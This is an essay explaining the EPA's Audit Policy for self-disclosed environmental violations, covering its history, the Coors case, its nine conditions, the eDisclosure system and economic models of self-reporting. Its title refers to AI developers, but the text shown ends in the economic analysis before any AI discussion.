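# The EPA Audit Policy: penalty relief for self-audit and disclosure, and what it suggests for AI developers

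## Why EPA offered penalty relief for self-audits

Under its Audit Policy, the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives or cuts the penalty for an organization that finds its own violation of environmental law, reports it promptly and corrects it. EPA issued the policy in December 1995 under the title "Incentives for Self-Policing" and revised it in April 2000. The policy covers all the federal environmental statutes that EPA administers, and companies, towns and federal agencies can all use it.

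EPA's *Environmental Auditing Policy Statement* (1986) defines a self-audit as a "systematic, documented, periodic and objective review" of how an organization's operations meet environmental requirements. In the mid-1990s GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, described audit teams working through a site with checklists, protocols and their own professional judgment. Audits supplement legally required monitoring and reporting, and at that time no law required firms to do them. Self-policing is a broader term for finding a violation, reporting it, correcting it and taking steps to prevent another.

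EPA wanted firms to audit themselves because it could not watch them all. Its *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995) admits that government resources are limited and that maximum compliance depends on firms' own efforts. Scale is part of the difficulty. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) reports that Occidental Petroleum had to send technicians with testing equipment to 140,000 separate points to keep its Texas facilities in compliance with leak rules. They took between 4 and 7 million readings, far more than a visiting inspector could gather.

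But an audit also creates a written record of what the firm did wrong. Pfaff and Sanchirico list the ways that record can reach an opponent: an aggrieved employee reports it, a court orders loyal employees to testify, the other side in a lawsuit obtains the files, or someone mails them to EPA. Without the audit, the violation might have stayed unknown to everyone, including the firm. A manager who recognizes this may audit less often or less thoroughly.

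### The Coors case

The example that industry cited most came from a brewery. Regulators had long considered brewing a clean business. California's air agency estimated in 1983 that the state's breweries made 20.7 million barrels of beer a year and released only 42.3 tons of volatile organic compounds (VOCs), vapors that contribute to smog. Scientists at the Coors Brewing Company in Colorado suspected that such official figures were too low, and in 1992 the company carried out a full study of its own emissions, which took 18 months and cost $1.5 million. The study traced the vapors to spilled beer. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, much of this beer runs off when the plant overfills cans and bottles to force out the air before sealing them. Coors made about 20 million barrels a year and released 650 to 750 tons of VOCs, some 17 times California's estimate for a similar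 amount of beer.

Coors gave the results to the authorities. In July 1993 the Colorado Department of Health responded with a compliance order and a $1.05 million penalty, the largest the state had ever imposed for air pollution. The fullest account of the order is *Carrots over Sticks* (Volokh 1997), an article in favor of the state audit laws by an analyst at the Reason Foundation, a think tank. The order listed 189 violations. Of these, 156 concerned missing notices and permits for sources nobody had known about before the audit, and 33 concerned the VOC emissions. The two sides settled in February 1994. Coors paid a $100,000 penalty and another $137,000, the state's estimate of what Coors had saved by not preventing the pollution. It also gave up 70 tons of emission allowances and accepted a two-year schedule for bringing every source into compliance.

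The story is less tidy than Coors's defenders made it. According to Creighton (1996), *Colorado's Environmental Audit Privilege Statute*, the health department maintained that the law required Coors to report the emissions anyway, which Coors denied. The state also gave up about nine-tenths of the punitive sum. The campaign for Colorado's audit law was older than the episode, which Volokh calls the law's catalyst. *Pollution Absolution*, a report in Denver's Westword from when the bill was pending, dates the lobbying to 1989, after small and medium-sized businesses complained that the state fined them when they reported their own violations. Coors had backed the bill from the start, and two earlier attempts had failed in the legislature before the fine gave supporters of the third a well-known example.

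### The two parts of a penalty

The two sums in the Coors settlement correspond to the two parts of an EPA civil penalty. The economic benefit is what the violator gained by not complying. For example, a plant that installs a required filter two years late has had the use of the money for two years and has paid nothing to run the filter. That gain counts even if the pollution hurt nobody. The gravity-based penalty is the rest, the punitive part, which grows with the seriousness of the violation.

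The division lets a regulator forgive the punishment without leaving the violator better off than a competitor that complied on time. A firm that hands back its economic benefit and pays nothing more ends up roughly where compliance would have put it. If it could keep the benefit too, breaking the law and confessing later would be a cheap way to borrow. EPA compared the charge for economic benefit to the interest that taxpayers expect to owe on late payments. If the 1995 federal terms had governed the Coors case and Coors had met all the conditions, the company would have saved the $100,000 but could still have owed the $137,000.

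### From the 1986 statement to the 2000 revision

EPA first responded to the fear of self-incrimination with limited assurances. Its 1986 statement encouraged auditing and said the agency would not routinely request audit reports, reasoning that routine requests would reduce both the number and the quality of audits. EPA could still ask for a report case by case, for instance when a company raised its own management practices as a defense or when intent was at issue in a criminal investigation. Twelve of the thirteen parties who commented on the draft had raised the subject of requests for audit reports, and most of them wanted firmer assurances. EPA also refused to promise fewer inspections or lighter enforcement in return for auditing, arguing that credible enforcement was itself a strong reason to audit. The most it offered was to consider a firm's "honest and genuine efforts" when deciding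 how to respond to a violation.

Coors told EPA that this did little to reassure industry. In 1991 the Department of Justice, which prosecutes environmental crimes, published guidance that treated auditing and voluntary disclosure as mitigating factors in its charging decisions, but it did not bind EPA. Business groups turned to the state legislatures. Between July 1993 and the end of May 1994, Oregon, Kentucky, Indiana and Colorado passed audit laws, and other states soon followed. By August 2001, 26 states had audit laws, according to an EPA list that Pfaff and Sanchirico reproduce.

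These laws provide an audit privilege, audit immunity, or both. The privilege keeps self-audit documents out of evidence and lets a firm refuse to hand them over. Immunity bars penalties for violations that a firm discloses itself. Of the 26 states, five had only the privilege, Rhode Island had only immunity, and 20 had both.

Colorado was the first state to grant immunity. Under its 1994 law, a firm that disclosed a violation was presumed immune from civil and administrative penalties, and from criminal penalties for negligent acts. To qualify, the firm had to find the violation through a voluntary self-evaluation, disclose it promptly, cooperate with the state and correct the problem within two years. If the health department thought a firm had not qualified, it had to prove this before a state commission or board. Firms with a recent pattern of serious violations could not claim immunity.

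EPA objected to the Colorado bill before it passed, and in May 1994 its head ordered a review of whether firms needed more encouragement to disclose what their audits found. EPA held public meetings in July 1994 and January 1995, published an interim policy in April 1995 and received more than 300 comments on it. It issued the final policy on December 22, 1995. Creighton argues that the states forced EPA to act, and the sequence of dates supports her.

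Under the final policy, EPA waives the whole gravity-based penalty if a firm meets nine conditions, one of which is that it found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system. A firm that meets only the other eight gets a 75% reduction. In both cases EPA can still collect the economic benefit, though it may forgive an insignificant amount. EPA also said it would generally not recommend criminal prosecution of a qualifying firm, and it repeated its 1986 commitment on audit reports. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) kept this structure after a review of the policy's first years. Its main changes gave firms 21 days instead of 10 to report a violation and made the policy easier to use for owners of several facilities and for buyers of existing ones.

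### The argument over privilege and immunity

Supporters of the state laws thought that EPA's policy did too little. Colorado's attorney general, Gale Norton, told EPA in 1994 that before the state law, "ignorance was rewarded" while firms that tried in good faith to comply took a risk. Supporters argued that immunity ends this perverse reward. They also wanted audits to be privileged because federal environmental statutes let private citizens sue polluters, and a regulator's promise to waive its own penalty doesn't stop those suits. Firms had tried to protect themselves by running audits through their lawyers, but Volokh points out that this protection can disappear once the findings go to the plant manager or the company's scientists, who could fix the problem. He also used EPA's argument for a level playing field against its policy, noting that Coors had paid for both the study and the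 settlement while rival brewers learned from its findings for free.

EPA had several objections to audit privilege. Privilege hides the facts that show what caused a violation, how much harm it did and who knew about it, both from prosecutors and from injured neighbors. The National District Attorneys Association made a similar point to Congress, since prosecutors often need company records to prove knowledge and intent. EPA also expected defendants to label almost any awkward document an audit, and each such claim to lead to what it called a mini-trial behind closed doors. A judge could lift Colorado's privilege for fraud, failure to correct the violation, danger to people outside the site or "compelling circumstances", and the privilege did not cover information that the law already required a firm to report. But someone has to argue each exception before a judge. Creighton thinks that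 under the new law Coors and the state would probably have gone to court over whether Coors had a duty to report, and spent more between them than the $237,000 settlement.

EPA's main objection to the immunity in Colorado's law was that it had no exception for economic benefit, so a firm could profit from a violation, disclose it and keep the profit. EPA had the better case on this point, because the wish to spare honest firms from punishment is a reason to waive the gravity-based penalty but not to let them keep the gain.

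Both sides of the debate over whether firms needed secrecy in order to audit cited the same 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. Volokh notes that nearly two-thirds of companies with audit programs said they would expand them if regulators dropped penalties for problems that the companies reported and corrected. He adds that more than 45% were unwilling to expand because an opponent could use the results against them. EPA notes that over 90% of companies that audited did so partly to find violations before inspectors did, and that companies without audits ranked confidentiality among their least important reasons for not auditing. These are statements of intention from firms with a stake in the answer, but taken at face value, they support penalty relief more clearly than they support privilege. The 45% figure does suggest a fear of litigation that EPA's offer could not remove,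 and EPA claimed only that its policy made privilege unnecessary "as against the government".

Opponents of the state laws also noted that regulators had seldom used voluntary audits to penalize companies. In 1994 the National Association of Attorneys General surveyed all fifty states and found one civil penalty case that had used a voluntary audit, excluding Coors because of the dispute over its duty to report. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it cannot include audits that firms were too worried to carry out. Colorado's law also showed little benefit to weigh against its drawbacks, since only six companies disclosed violations in its first year. Statistical comparisons of states with and without such laws came later.

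EPA had leverage in this dispute because states run many federal environmental programs on its behalf and must show that they can enforce them. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, a state's maximum civil penalty for permit violations must be at least $10,000 a day. In 1995 EPA proposed to withhold full approval from Idaho's air permit program because of the state's immunity law. The Colorado Attorney General's opinion No. 98-3 records EPA's view that Colorado could no longer run its water discharge permits under the Clean Water Act because of its self-audit law. Michigan's environmental commissioner and 14 counterparts wrote to EPA's head in November 1996, asking the agency not to interfere without solid evidence of harm. The Independence Institute, a Colorado think tank that supported the state law, called EPA's conduct an intimidation campaign.

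### Guidance instead of a regulation

The Audit Policy guides EPA's staff when they negotiate settlements. It gives firms no rights they can enforce in court, and the parties are not meant to invoke it at a hearing or trial. EPA may depart from it based on the facts of a case and may revise it without public notice. The policy also does not bind the Department of Justice, which makes its own decisions about criminal charges.

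Many companies asked EPA to turn the policy into a regulation, which they thought would make its application more consistent and predictable. The agency left the question open in 1995 and refused in 2000, because its review had found that the policy was working well and because a policy is much easier to amend than a regulation. The longer reporting period shows the advantage of that flexibility, but the flexibility is also a drawback for a cautious firm, which must report its violation before learning whether EPA will grant the relief. EPA tried to reduce that uncertainty by expecting its employees to follow the policy, publishing the settlements it reached, and replacing the interim policy's reduction of "up to" 75% with a flat 75%.

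## The rules and how a disclosure is handled

If a firm meets all nine conditions in the 2000 policy except systematic discovery, its penalty relief drops to 75%. A firm that misses any of the other eight gets none under the policy, although EPA staff may still give it some credit for good faith under the ordinary penalty rules for the law it broke. The firm must show that it qualifies.

### Finding and reporting the violation

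Systematic discovery means the firm found the violation through a self-audit or a compliance management system, which is its day-to-day procedures for preventing, catching and correcting violations. EPA waives the whole gravity-based penalty only for these firms because it believes audits and such systems prevent violations as well as find them.

A firm that relies on a management system must prove more than one that ran an audit. It must document that it has written compliance standards, tells its staff about them, makes someone at each facility responsible for meeting them, and monitors itself. Employees must be able to report violations without fear of retaliation, and managers must have incentives to care about compliance, including discipline for ignoring it. The firm also needs a procedure for correcting the violations it finds. EPA adapted these criteria from existing codes of practice,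 including the federal sentencing guidelines for organizations. EPA can also require the firm to publish a description of its system. A firm fails the condition if it finds a violation by chance, for example when a new employee happens to notice a missing permit.

A firm doesn't need EPA's permission to begin an audit. According to EPA's FAQ on the policy (EPA, 2021), firms also don't have to announce an audit in advance or finish it by a particular date.

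The discovery must also be voluntary, which excludes anything a firm found by a check that a law, permit, order or settlement required. For example, a firm can't get relief for excess pollution recorded by a continuous smokestack monitor that its permit requires, or for violations it finds in wastewater samples required by its discharge permit or in an audit required by an earlier settlement. EPA makes an exception for audits that are part of a comprehensive environmental management system under a settlement, because it did not want to discourage firms from agreeing to set up such systems.

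This condition excludes much ordinary pollution from the policy. Under Title V of the Clean Air Act, holders of operating permits must certify at least once a year whether they comply with the permit's terms, and EPA generally treats any violation a firm finds while preparing the certificate as a required discovery. The firm can still qualify if it finds and discloses the violation well before the permit application and independently of it. Plants that the law already requires to monitor their emissions closely can therefore find fewer violations that qualify for relief.

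"Voluntary" refers to how the firm found the violation, not to whether it had to report it. Suppose a company searches its old files on its own initiative and finds that it never submitted a required chemical report. It must still submit the report, but the discovery counts as voluntary because nobody required the search. Coors and Colorado argued over whether Coors had a duty to report its emissions. Under this rule, that dispute would not have counted against Coors, because it had undertaken the study on its own.

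The firm then has 21 days to disclose the violation to EPA in writing, or less if another law sets a shorter deadline. For instance, a firm must report an unpermitted release of a hazardous substance immediately. The 21 days start when anyone who works for the facility or acts on its behalf has an "objectively reasonable basis" for suspecting a violation. EPA judges this by what a prudent person with the same information would have believed, even if the employee honestly thought everything was fine. Contractors who work on the site can count as employees or agents.

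Firms fail this condition by waiting. A cautious company will want its lawyers to confirm a suspected violation, or will hold the finding until the auditors have written their report, and by then the 21 days may be over. A six-month audit can start several 21-day periods, each on the day someone had reason to suspect a particular violation. A finding at one site can also start the period for another. If a company discovers a violation at one plant and has the same equipment and operations elsewhere, EPA expects it to report the likely violations at the other plants at the same time. If the plants differ, the company may check them first.

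A firm can report that it "may have" broken the law without admitting that it did, and EPA advises a firm in doubt to disclose and let the regulators decide. EPA wants early notice so that it can respond if it needs to, and it treats promptness as a sign of good faith. The rule is still hard on large organizations, because a technician's knowledge counts as the company's even if the technician tells nobody.

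The firm must also come forward before others expose the violation. It loses eligibility once a federal, state or local agency has begun to inspect or investigate the facility or has sent it a request for information. It also loses eligibility if a citizens' group has given notice of a lawsuit or complained to EPA, even in an informal letter, if an employee has reported the violation to the government without the company's authority, or if a regulator was about to find the violation. These rules are meant to make firms look for violations on their own initiative instead of confessing when they hear that a case is coming. The rule on whistleblowers also gives a company a strong reason to listen to its staff, because an employee who notices a violation starts the 21-day disclosure period and can end the company's chance of relief by going to the government before that period is over.

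EPA applies this condition with some flexibility. A company that did not know about a civil investigation may still get relief if it disclosed in good faith, though this doesn't extend to criminal investigations. An inspection at one plant does not automatically rule out relief for violations the company finds at its other plants. If EPA staff suggest that a company audit itself, the violations it finds can normally still qualify. But if EPA inspectors find a violation during an audit before the auditors do, the company can't claim relief for it unless it had notified EPA beforehand or had one of the audit agreements that EPA now signs only with new owners.

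### Correction, repeat violations and exclusions

A firm has 60 days from discovery to correct the violation and must certify in writing that it has done so. It must also remedy any harm. A firm that takes all 21 days to report therefore has 39 days left. EPA can demand a faster correction to protect public health or the environment. It can also allow more time, for instance if the firm has to buy equipment, provided the firm gives written notice before the 60 days end. In complicated cases EPA may require a public written agreement or a court decree with a schedule.

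Some violations can't be corrected after the fact, such as shipping hazardous waste without the required paperwork or selling a building without first completing a required task. EPA may still grant relief in these cases. It looks at whether the firm has taken appropriate measures to prevent another violation and done whatever else it still can, such as carrying out the missed task late.

The firm must agree in writing to take steps to prevent the violation from happening again, such as improving its audits. It only has to make the commitment when it discloses, but if it doesn't follow through, it may be ineligible for relief the next time.

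The same violation, or a closely related one, must not have occurred at the same facility in the past three years. If a company has several facilities, the violation must not have been part of a pattern across them in the past five years. A firm that already knew about a problem and had a chance to fix it has a weak claim to leniency. EPA argues that fixed periods let firms know in advance whether they can use the policy. A past violation counts if the government identified it in a document such as an order, a complaint, a consent agreement or a notice of violation. An earlier grant of penalty relief also counts, so a firm can't use the Audit Policy to excuse the same lapse every year.

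The three- or five-year period starts on the date of the notice, not the date of the violation. In EPA's example, a firm fails to file a report on January 1, 2020, receives a notice of violation on June 1 and settles the case on December 1. The period starts on June 1. The 2021 answers also correct the explanatory text of the 2000 policy, which had listed inspection reports and citizen suits as examples of notice. EPA no longer treats either as notice, although either may prevent a firm from meeting the condition on independent discovery.

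EPA has not specified how many violations make a pattern. It looks at when the violations occurred, so if a company audits all its plants and discloses hundreds of similar violations together, EPA counts them as one disclosure when deciding whether there is a pattern. If EPA counted each plant separately, the companies with the most thorough audits would be the most likely to be disqualified. EPA found a corporate pattern in less than 1% of cases between 1995 and 2020.

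Two kinds of violation are ineligible for relief however well the firm behaves afterwards. The first is a violation that caused serious actual harm, or that may have presented an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. EPA has applied this exclusion narrowly, although the words "may have" could cover many accidents that hurt nobody. It does not treat the release of a pollutant as serious harm in itself, and it refused relief on this ground fewer than a dozen times among the nearly 28,000 facilities with disclosures between 1995 and 2020. One of those cases involved the evacuation of the surrounding community, and another involved the death of an employee.

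The policy also excludes violations of the specific terms of an order or settlement. A firm would have little reason to keep to a settlement if it could break the terms, disclose the violation and pay no penalty.

Finally, the firm must cooperate by giving EPA the information needed to judge whether the firm qualifies, and it must not hide, destroy or tamper with evidence. EPA will ask for the audit report only if it needs the information for that judgment and cannot readily get it elsewhere. A regional office that wants to see a report must notify headquarters.

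### What the firm gets in return

The table shows how the relief works for a violation with a gravity-based penalty of $100,000 and an economic benefit of $20,000.

| Outcome | Gravity-based penalty | Economic benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| 75% relief | $25,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 |
| Full relief | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Full relief, and EPA waives the benefit as insignificant | $0 | $0 | $0 |

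This firm saves $25,000 if it finds the violation through an audit or a management system rather than by chance. If the firm would have come across the violation anyway, that saving is the most the policy itself contributes toward the cost of an audit that finds one such violation.

The saving depends heavily on how much the firm gained by breaking the law. If the gain had been $200,000, full relief would have cut the bill by one-third, from $300,000 to $200,000, instead of by five-sixths as in the table. Relief therefore removes nearly all of the penalty for a missing report, which saved the firm almost nothing, but a much smaller share for pollution controls that the firm put off for years. Collecting the gain is fair to competitors that paid to comply on time, but it makes the offer least generous for the violations whose correction would do the most good.

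EPA has some discretion over what counts as an insignificant benefit. According to EPA, staff generally follow the penalty policy for the particular law, and many of those policies set an amount below which the agency does not routinely try to collect. EPA is less willing to waive the benefit if doing so would leave a law-abiding competitor at a clear disadvantage.

A firm that gets 75% relief can sometimes reduce the remaining 25%, but only by doing more than the policy requires, such as correcting the violation faster or more thoroughly than usual. Prompt disclosure earns no extra credit because it is already a condition of the 75% relief. EPA acknowledges that some of its penalty policies for individual laws offer reductions of 80% or more to firms that disclose violations they did not find systematically. The Audit Policy generally applies instead, so these firms get 75%. EPA's reason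 is that the Audit Policy is the more detailed statement of its national strategy.

The firm also keeps the assurance about audit reports that EPA first gave in 1986. Under the 2000 policy, EPA will not request or use an audit report to start an investigation, but it may seek any relevant information if it has independent reason to believe that a violation occurred. The policy defines an audit report as only the analysis, conclusions and recommendations, which excludes the data that the auditors collected and what witnesses say about the audit.

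### Criminal violations

When a violation is a crime, EPA offers not to recommend that prosecutors charge the firm. A firm can qualify without systematic discovery if it meets the other eight conditions, acted in good faith, and adopts a systematic approach to preventing another violation.

EPA's offer not to recommend criminal charges does not extend to a firm whose management commonly conceals or condones violations, or whose senior officials knew about the violation or deliberately avoided knowing. The exclusion for serious harm and endangerment also applies. Even when EPA does not recommend charges against the firm, it may recommend them against individual managers and employees, or against a subsidiary. This creates a conflict of interest inside the company, because the people who know most about a crime may have committed it, and a disclosure can protect their employer while exposing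 them.

Disclosures of possible crimes go through a separate procedure. A firm can disclose to EPA's regional criminal investigators, the Justice Department or EPA's Voluntary Disclosure Board, which the agency created in 1997 to keep its decisions consistent. EPA then expects much more from the firm than in a civil case, including all the documents it requests, access to all employees and to the people who carried out the audit, and the part of the audit report that revealed the violation. The board monitors the investigation and makes a recommendation to the head of EPA's criminal enforcement office, who then makes a recommendation to the prosecutors. The Justice Department makes the final decision and can prosecute even a firm that met all of EPA's conditions.

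### Filing through eDisclosure

Until 2015, firms disclosed violations by writing to EPA, and agency staff handled each disclosure by correspondence, including requests for more time. EPA received hundreds of new disclosures every year, and it acknowledged in its *Notice of eDisclosure Portal Launch* (2015) that the volume had "taxed the Agency's ability to promptly resolve all pending disclosures". On December 9, 2015, EPA moved almost all civil disclosures to eDisclosure, an online system that processes them automatically. The nine conditions did not change.

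About half of the disclosures EPA was receiving concerned reports under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), which requires firms to report on the chemicals they hold and release. EPA had long experience with these cases and could easily check whether a firm had since filed the missing report, so it put them in a separate group, Category 1, which the system can resolve without a decision by EPA staff.

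Suppose a chemical distributor audits its warehouses and discovers on day 0 that it never filed an EPCRA inventory report for one of them. It registers with EPA's electronic filing system, which verifies its identity, and enters the disclosure by day 21. If day 21 falls on a weekend or federal holiday, the deadline moves to the next business day. The distributor must specify the legal provisions it may have violated. It must also leave out confidential business information, because the system isn't built to handle it and EPA generally expects to release disclosures to the public.

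The distributor has until day 60 to file the missing report. It must then certify, within 60 days of its disclosure, that it has corrected the violation and met all the conditions of the Audit Policy. A distributor that disclosed on day 10 must certify by day 70, and one that disclosed on day 21 by day 81. Before submitting, it can preview the outcome of its draft answers. Once it submits, the system immediately issues an electronic notice of determination confirming that the case is resolved with no penalty. The notice holds only if the certification was accurate and complete. EPA checks a sample of Category 1 cases and can revoke a notice by hand.

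Category 1 excludes an EPCRA violation if the firm failed to report an actual chemical release, gained a significant economic benefit from the violation, did not find it systematically, or asks for more time to correct it. These violations go into Category 2, together with all violations of other environmental laws.

Suppose the same audit also showed that the distributor was running equipment without a required air permit. The distributor again has until day 21 to disclose and day 60 to correct the violation, but this time it can extend the correction deadline to day 90 by asking, without giving a reason. If it needs longer, it must give a reason and finish by day 180. The system then moves the due date for the certificate but neither grants nor refuses the longer extension, so EPA can decide afterwards that the correction came too late. Here the distributor depends on an agency to issue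 the permit, and EPA allows it to certify once it has filed a complete application.

After the distributor certifies, the system sends a letter confirming that EPA received the disclosure. EPA will decide whether the distributor qualifies for relief only "if and when" it considers enforcement. In the meantime, its staff screen Category 2 disclosures for serious concerns such as criminal conduct and imminent hazards. In 2022, however, EPA's Inspector General criticized the agency's handling of eDisclosure.

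EPA describes the acknowledgement letter as an electronic receipt, and argues that it has significant value because it may demonstrate good faith if EPA later considers a penalty. That is true, but the firm gets much less than it would in Category 1. A firm that forgot to file a form learns at once that it owes no penalty, while a firm that discloses illegal emissions may never learn whether EPA accepts that it met the conditions, because EPA decides this only if it is already considering a case against the firm. For most such firms, hearing nothing from EPA may be nearly as good as a waiver, but a cautious lawyer would not treat the matter as settled.

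EPA used the same approach to clear its backlog. Firms with unresolved EPCRA disclosures had 120 days to resubmit them through the new system. EPA continued to deal individually with cases under audit agreements or in significant settlement talks. It moved all other pending disclosures into Category 2 and used the published notice as their acknowledgement letter.

A firm's risk from an open Category 2 case depends on how readily EPA enforces the law. D'Angelo and Green (2025), in *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, describe an approach that appears to rely more on compliance assistance and voluntary disclosure and less on adversarial enforcement. If so, fewer firms with acknowledgement letters will face a penalty or get a decision on their disclosure.

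The system cannot extend the 21-day deadline, although the 2000 policy had allowed EPA staff to accept a late disclosure in exceptional cases. A firm that reports on day 22 automatically receives an ineligibility letter. It may still upload an explanation, and EPA will take the disclosure into account if it later considers a penalty. A firm cannot revise or withdraw a certificate after submitting it, even to correct a simple error. EPA welcomes letters and meetings about a problem, particularly if there may be a threat to health, but does not count them as disclosures under the policy.

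A firm can withdraw a disclosure before it certifies, for instance if it finds that no violation occurred. EPA keeps a record of the withdrawn disclosure but does not intend to routinely use such records to start investigations. Because the deadline is short, firms often have to disclose before they know the facts, and they would hesitate to do so if a mistaken report made an inspection more likely.

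Before the 2015 notice, EPA presumed that it should withhold unresolved disclosures requested under the Freedom of Information Act. The notice replaced this with a presumption in favor of release, and EPA generally expects to make disclosures in both categories available within a relatively short time. EPA sees little if any risk that a citizens' group will sue a firm that has already corrected its violation. A firm that needs 180 days to install equipment is more exposed to a suit, because it is still breaking the law while its disclosure is on file. EPA may withhold such a disclosure, but it decides case by case, so the firm can't rely on confidentiality.

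A firm may also have to consider its state regulator, because a disclosure to one government does not resolve the other's claim. Only EPA can resolve violations of federal programs that no state runs, such as EPCRA. Where a state's audit program resembles EPA's, the two agencies sometimes have an understanding that each will generally defer to the other, so a firm may decide that one disclosure is enough.

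### New owners

By 2008 EPA had resolved disclosures from more than 3,500 organizations. More than half of the disclosures concerned reporting, though, and correcting a report may not reduce pollution by much. The agency wanted disclosures of violations that put pollutants into the air and water, and it decided that recent buyers of facilities were the best people to ask. A buyer often inspects the site anyway, may have money set aside for repairs, and has no reason to defend what the previous owner did.

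The ordinary terms gave buyers a reason to hesitate, because a new owner could still face a substantial bill for economic benefit, including money the seller had saved (EPA, 2008). EPA's *Interim Approach to Applying the Audit Policy to New Owners* therefore offers new owners better terms, and it has remained in use since.

A new owner pays no penalty for the period before it bought the facility. If it corrects the violation on time, it also pays nothing for delaying the purchase of equipment or for any unfair competitive advantage. EPA collects only what the new owner saved on operation and maintenance after buying the facility. Suppose a plant has run for five years without a required filter. The buyer discloses this, installs the filter four months after buying the plant, and pays the operating and maintenance costs it avoided during those four months. EPA may still pursue the seller,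 who gets no relief from the buyer's disclosure.

The policy is open to a buyer that was not responsible for environmental compliance at the facility before the purchase and could not have prevented the violation, which must have begun under the previous owner. The buyer and seller cannot have had the same parent company, and neither can have held the largest ownership share in the other, so a corporation cannot qualify by selling a plant from one of its companies to another. EPA chose these tests because its staff can apply them without studying each deal's history, and it relies on buyers to certify that they meet them.

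The owner counts as new for nine months after the deal closes. In that time it can disclose violations individually, or it can sign an audit agreement with EPA that sets out which sites it will examine, under which laws and by what dates. The agreement suspends the 21-day disclosure deadline for the violations it covers. It also protects the new owner if EPA inspects during the audit, as long as the inspection began after the agreement and the violations found are within its scope. A new owner without an agreement has 45 days from the closing to disclose what it learned before the purchase. For anything it discovers later, it has 21 days from the discovery or 45 days from the closing, whichever is later.

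EPA also relaxes several conditions for these buyers. An inspection before the purchase counts as systematic discovery even though the buyer does it only once. A buyer can get relief for violations that required monitoring would have revealed, as long as it discloses them or signs an agreement before that monitoring is first due. A buyer's record at its other plants generally doesn't count against it. Even violations that caused serious harm can qualify if they began under the previous owner and did not lead to a death, an evacuation or a similar catastrophe.

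These terms are easier to justify for buyers than for everyone, because a penalty can't deter a firm from a violation that somebody else committed. EPA still saw a risk that the terms would discourage buyers from investigating a site properly before purchase, and it reserved the right to change or drop them. New owners who want these terms must apply to EPA staff directly. Those who use eDisclosure get only the ordinary terms.

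### Small businesses

Businesses with 100 or fewer employees can use a separate Small Business Compliance Policy. According to EPA's *Small Business Compliance* page, the policy carries out a section of a 1996 act of Congress on fair enforcement for small firms. EPA counts everyone who works for the business, including those outside the United States.

The small business policy grew out of free compliance assistance from the government. Under an early version, a small business could get relief for violations found when it asked for that help. EPA (1996) extended this relief to small businesses that had paid for their own audits, because it thought they deserved similar treatment. Under the 1996 terms, EPA would waive up to the whole gravity-based penalty but could still collect a significant economic benefit, as it can under the Audit Policy. EPA's 2000 revision changed which ways of finding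 a violation count as voluntary, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*.

A small business has the same 21 days to disclose a violation but 90 days, instead of 60, to correct it. For Category 2 violations, it can take another 90 days without giving a reason. It can have up to 360 days from discovery if it needs the time to put pollution prevention measures in place, meaning changes that keep it from producing the pollution. Routine EPCRA violations that meet the small business conditions fall into Category 1, so the system resolves them automatically with no penalty.

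The small business policy is stricter about a firm's record. A business doesn't qualify if it has received even a warning letter or field citation for the same requirement in the past three years, or if it has faced two or more enforcement actions for any environmental violations in the past five years.

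## What economic models and laboratory tests predict

Economic models of self-policing start from economist Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime. In his model, a person breaks the law when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The firm in the penalty table gained $20,000 by breaking the law and would owe $120,000 if EPA found out. If the chance of detection is 10%, the average penalty is $12,000, and a firm that cares only about money will break the law. If the chance is 25%, the average penalty is $30,000, and the firm will comply.

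In this model, deterrence depends only on the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size, so a regulator can save money by inspecting rarely and punishing severely. A 10% chance of a $300,000 penalty deters as well as a 50% chance of a $60,000 penalty and needs a fifth of the inspections.

### What self-reporting adds

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added the option of confessing to Becker's model. Someone who reports a harmful act pays a fixed sanction, and the regulator doesn't examine them. Someone who doesn't report faces the same chance of examination and the same penalty as before. Violators therefore confess if the fixed sanction is no higher than the detection probability times the penalty. If the regulator sets the sanction at exactly that level, violators pay as much on average as before, so the same people break the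 law, but they all confess.

The regulator saves the cost of inspecting firms that confess. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms are in violation, the penalty is $120,000, and the regulator inspects a random 10% of firms. It carries out 100 inspections, catches about 30 violators and collects about $3.6 million. If it instead offers to accept $12,000 from any firm that confesses, all 300 violators take the offer. The regulator collects the same $3.6 million and has to inspect only 70 of the other 700 firms. It can't cancel those 70 inspections, even though they will find no violations, because the violators confessed only to avoid the risk of being inspected.

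Self-reporting also replaces an uncertain penalty with a known one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that these advantages depend on how the regulator enforces the law and disappear under some enforcement methods.

Arun Malik independently identified the saving on inspections in 1993. He also considered the cost of imposing penalties, which self-reporting could raise or lower. In the example, the regulator penalizes 300 firms instead of 30, but each penalty may cost less to impose. *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (Murphy and Stranlund 2005) explains Malik's argument that a firm that confesses has admitted liability, so the regulator needs less evidence and the firm is less likely to fight the penalty. EPA's automatic notices for missing chemical reports are an extreme case, since they cost the agency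 almost nothing.

In the models described so far, self-reporting changes who pays and what enforcement costs, but not how much harm violators do. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes 1999) adds cleanup to the model. A regulator can require cleanup from every firm that reports, but a firm that keeps quiet pays for cleanup only if it is caught. Innes (2001) adds the money that violators spend on avoiding detection and punishment, which a firm no longer needs to spend once it has reported. The point about cleanup is the best economic argument for EPA's willingness to give up penalties, because the Audit Policy requires correction from every firm that gets relief.

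### When disclosure pays

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators know what they have done and decide only whether to admit it. A firm considering the Audit Policy decides whether to audit, whether to correct what the audit finds, and whether to disclose it. Disclosure is the easiest of these decisions to analyze, so this section starts there and works backward.

Let *G* be the gravity-based penalty, *B* the economic benefit and *p* the detection probability. Let *w* be the share of the gravity-based penalty that EPA waives, which is 1 with full relief and 0.75 without systematic discovery. Assume for now that the firm will correct the violation in any case and that correcting it does not change the chance of detection. Disclosure then pays if

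(1 − *w*) × *G* + *B* ≤ *p* × (*G* + *B*).

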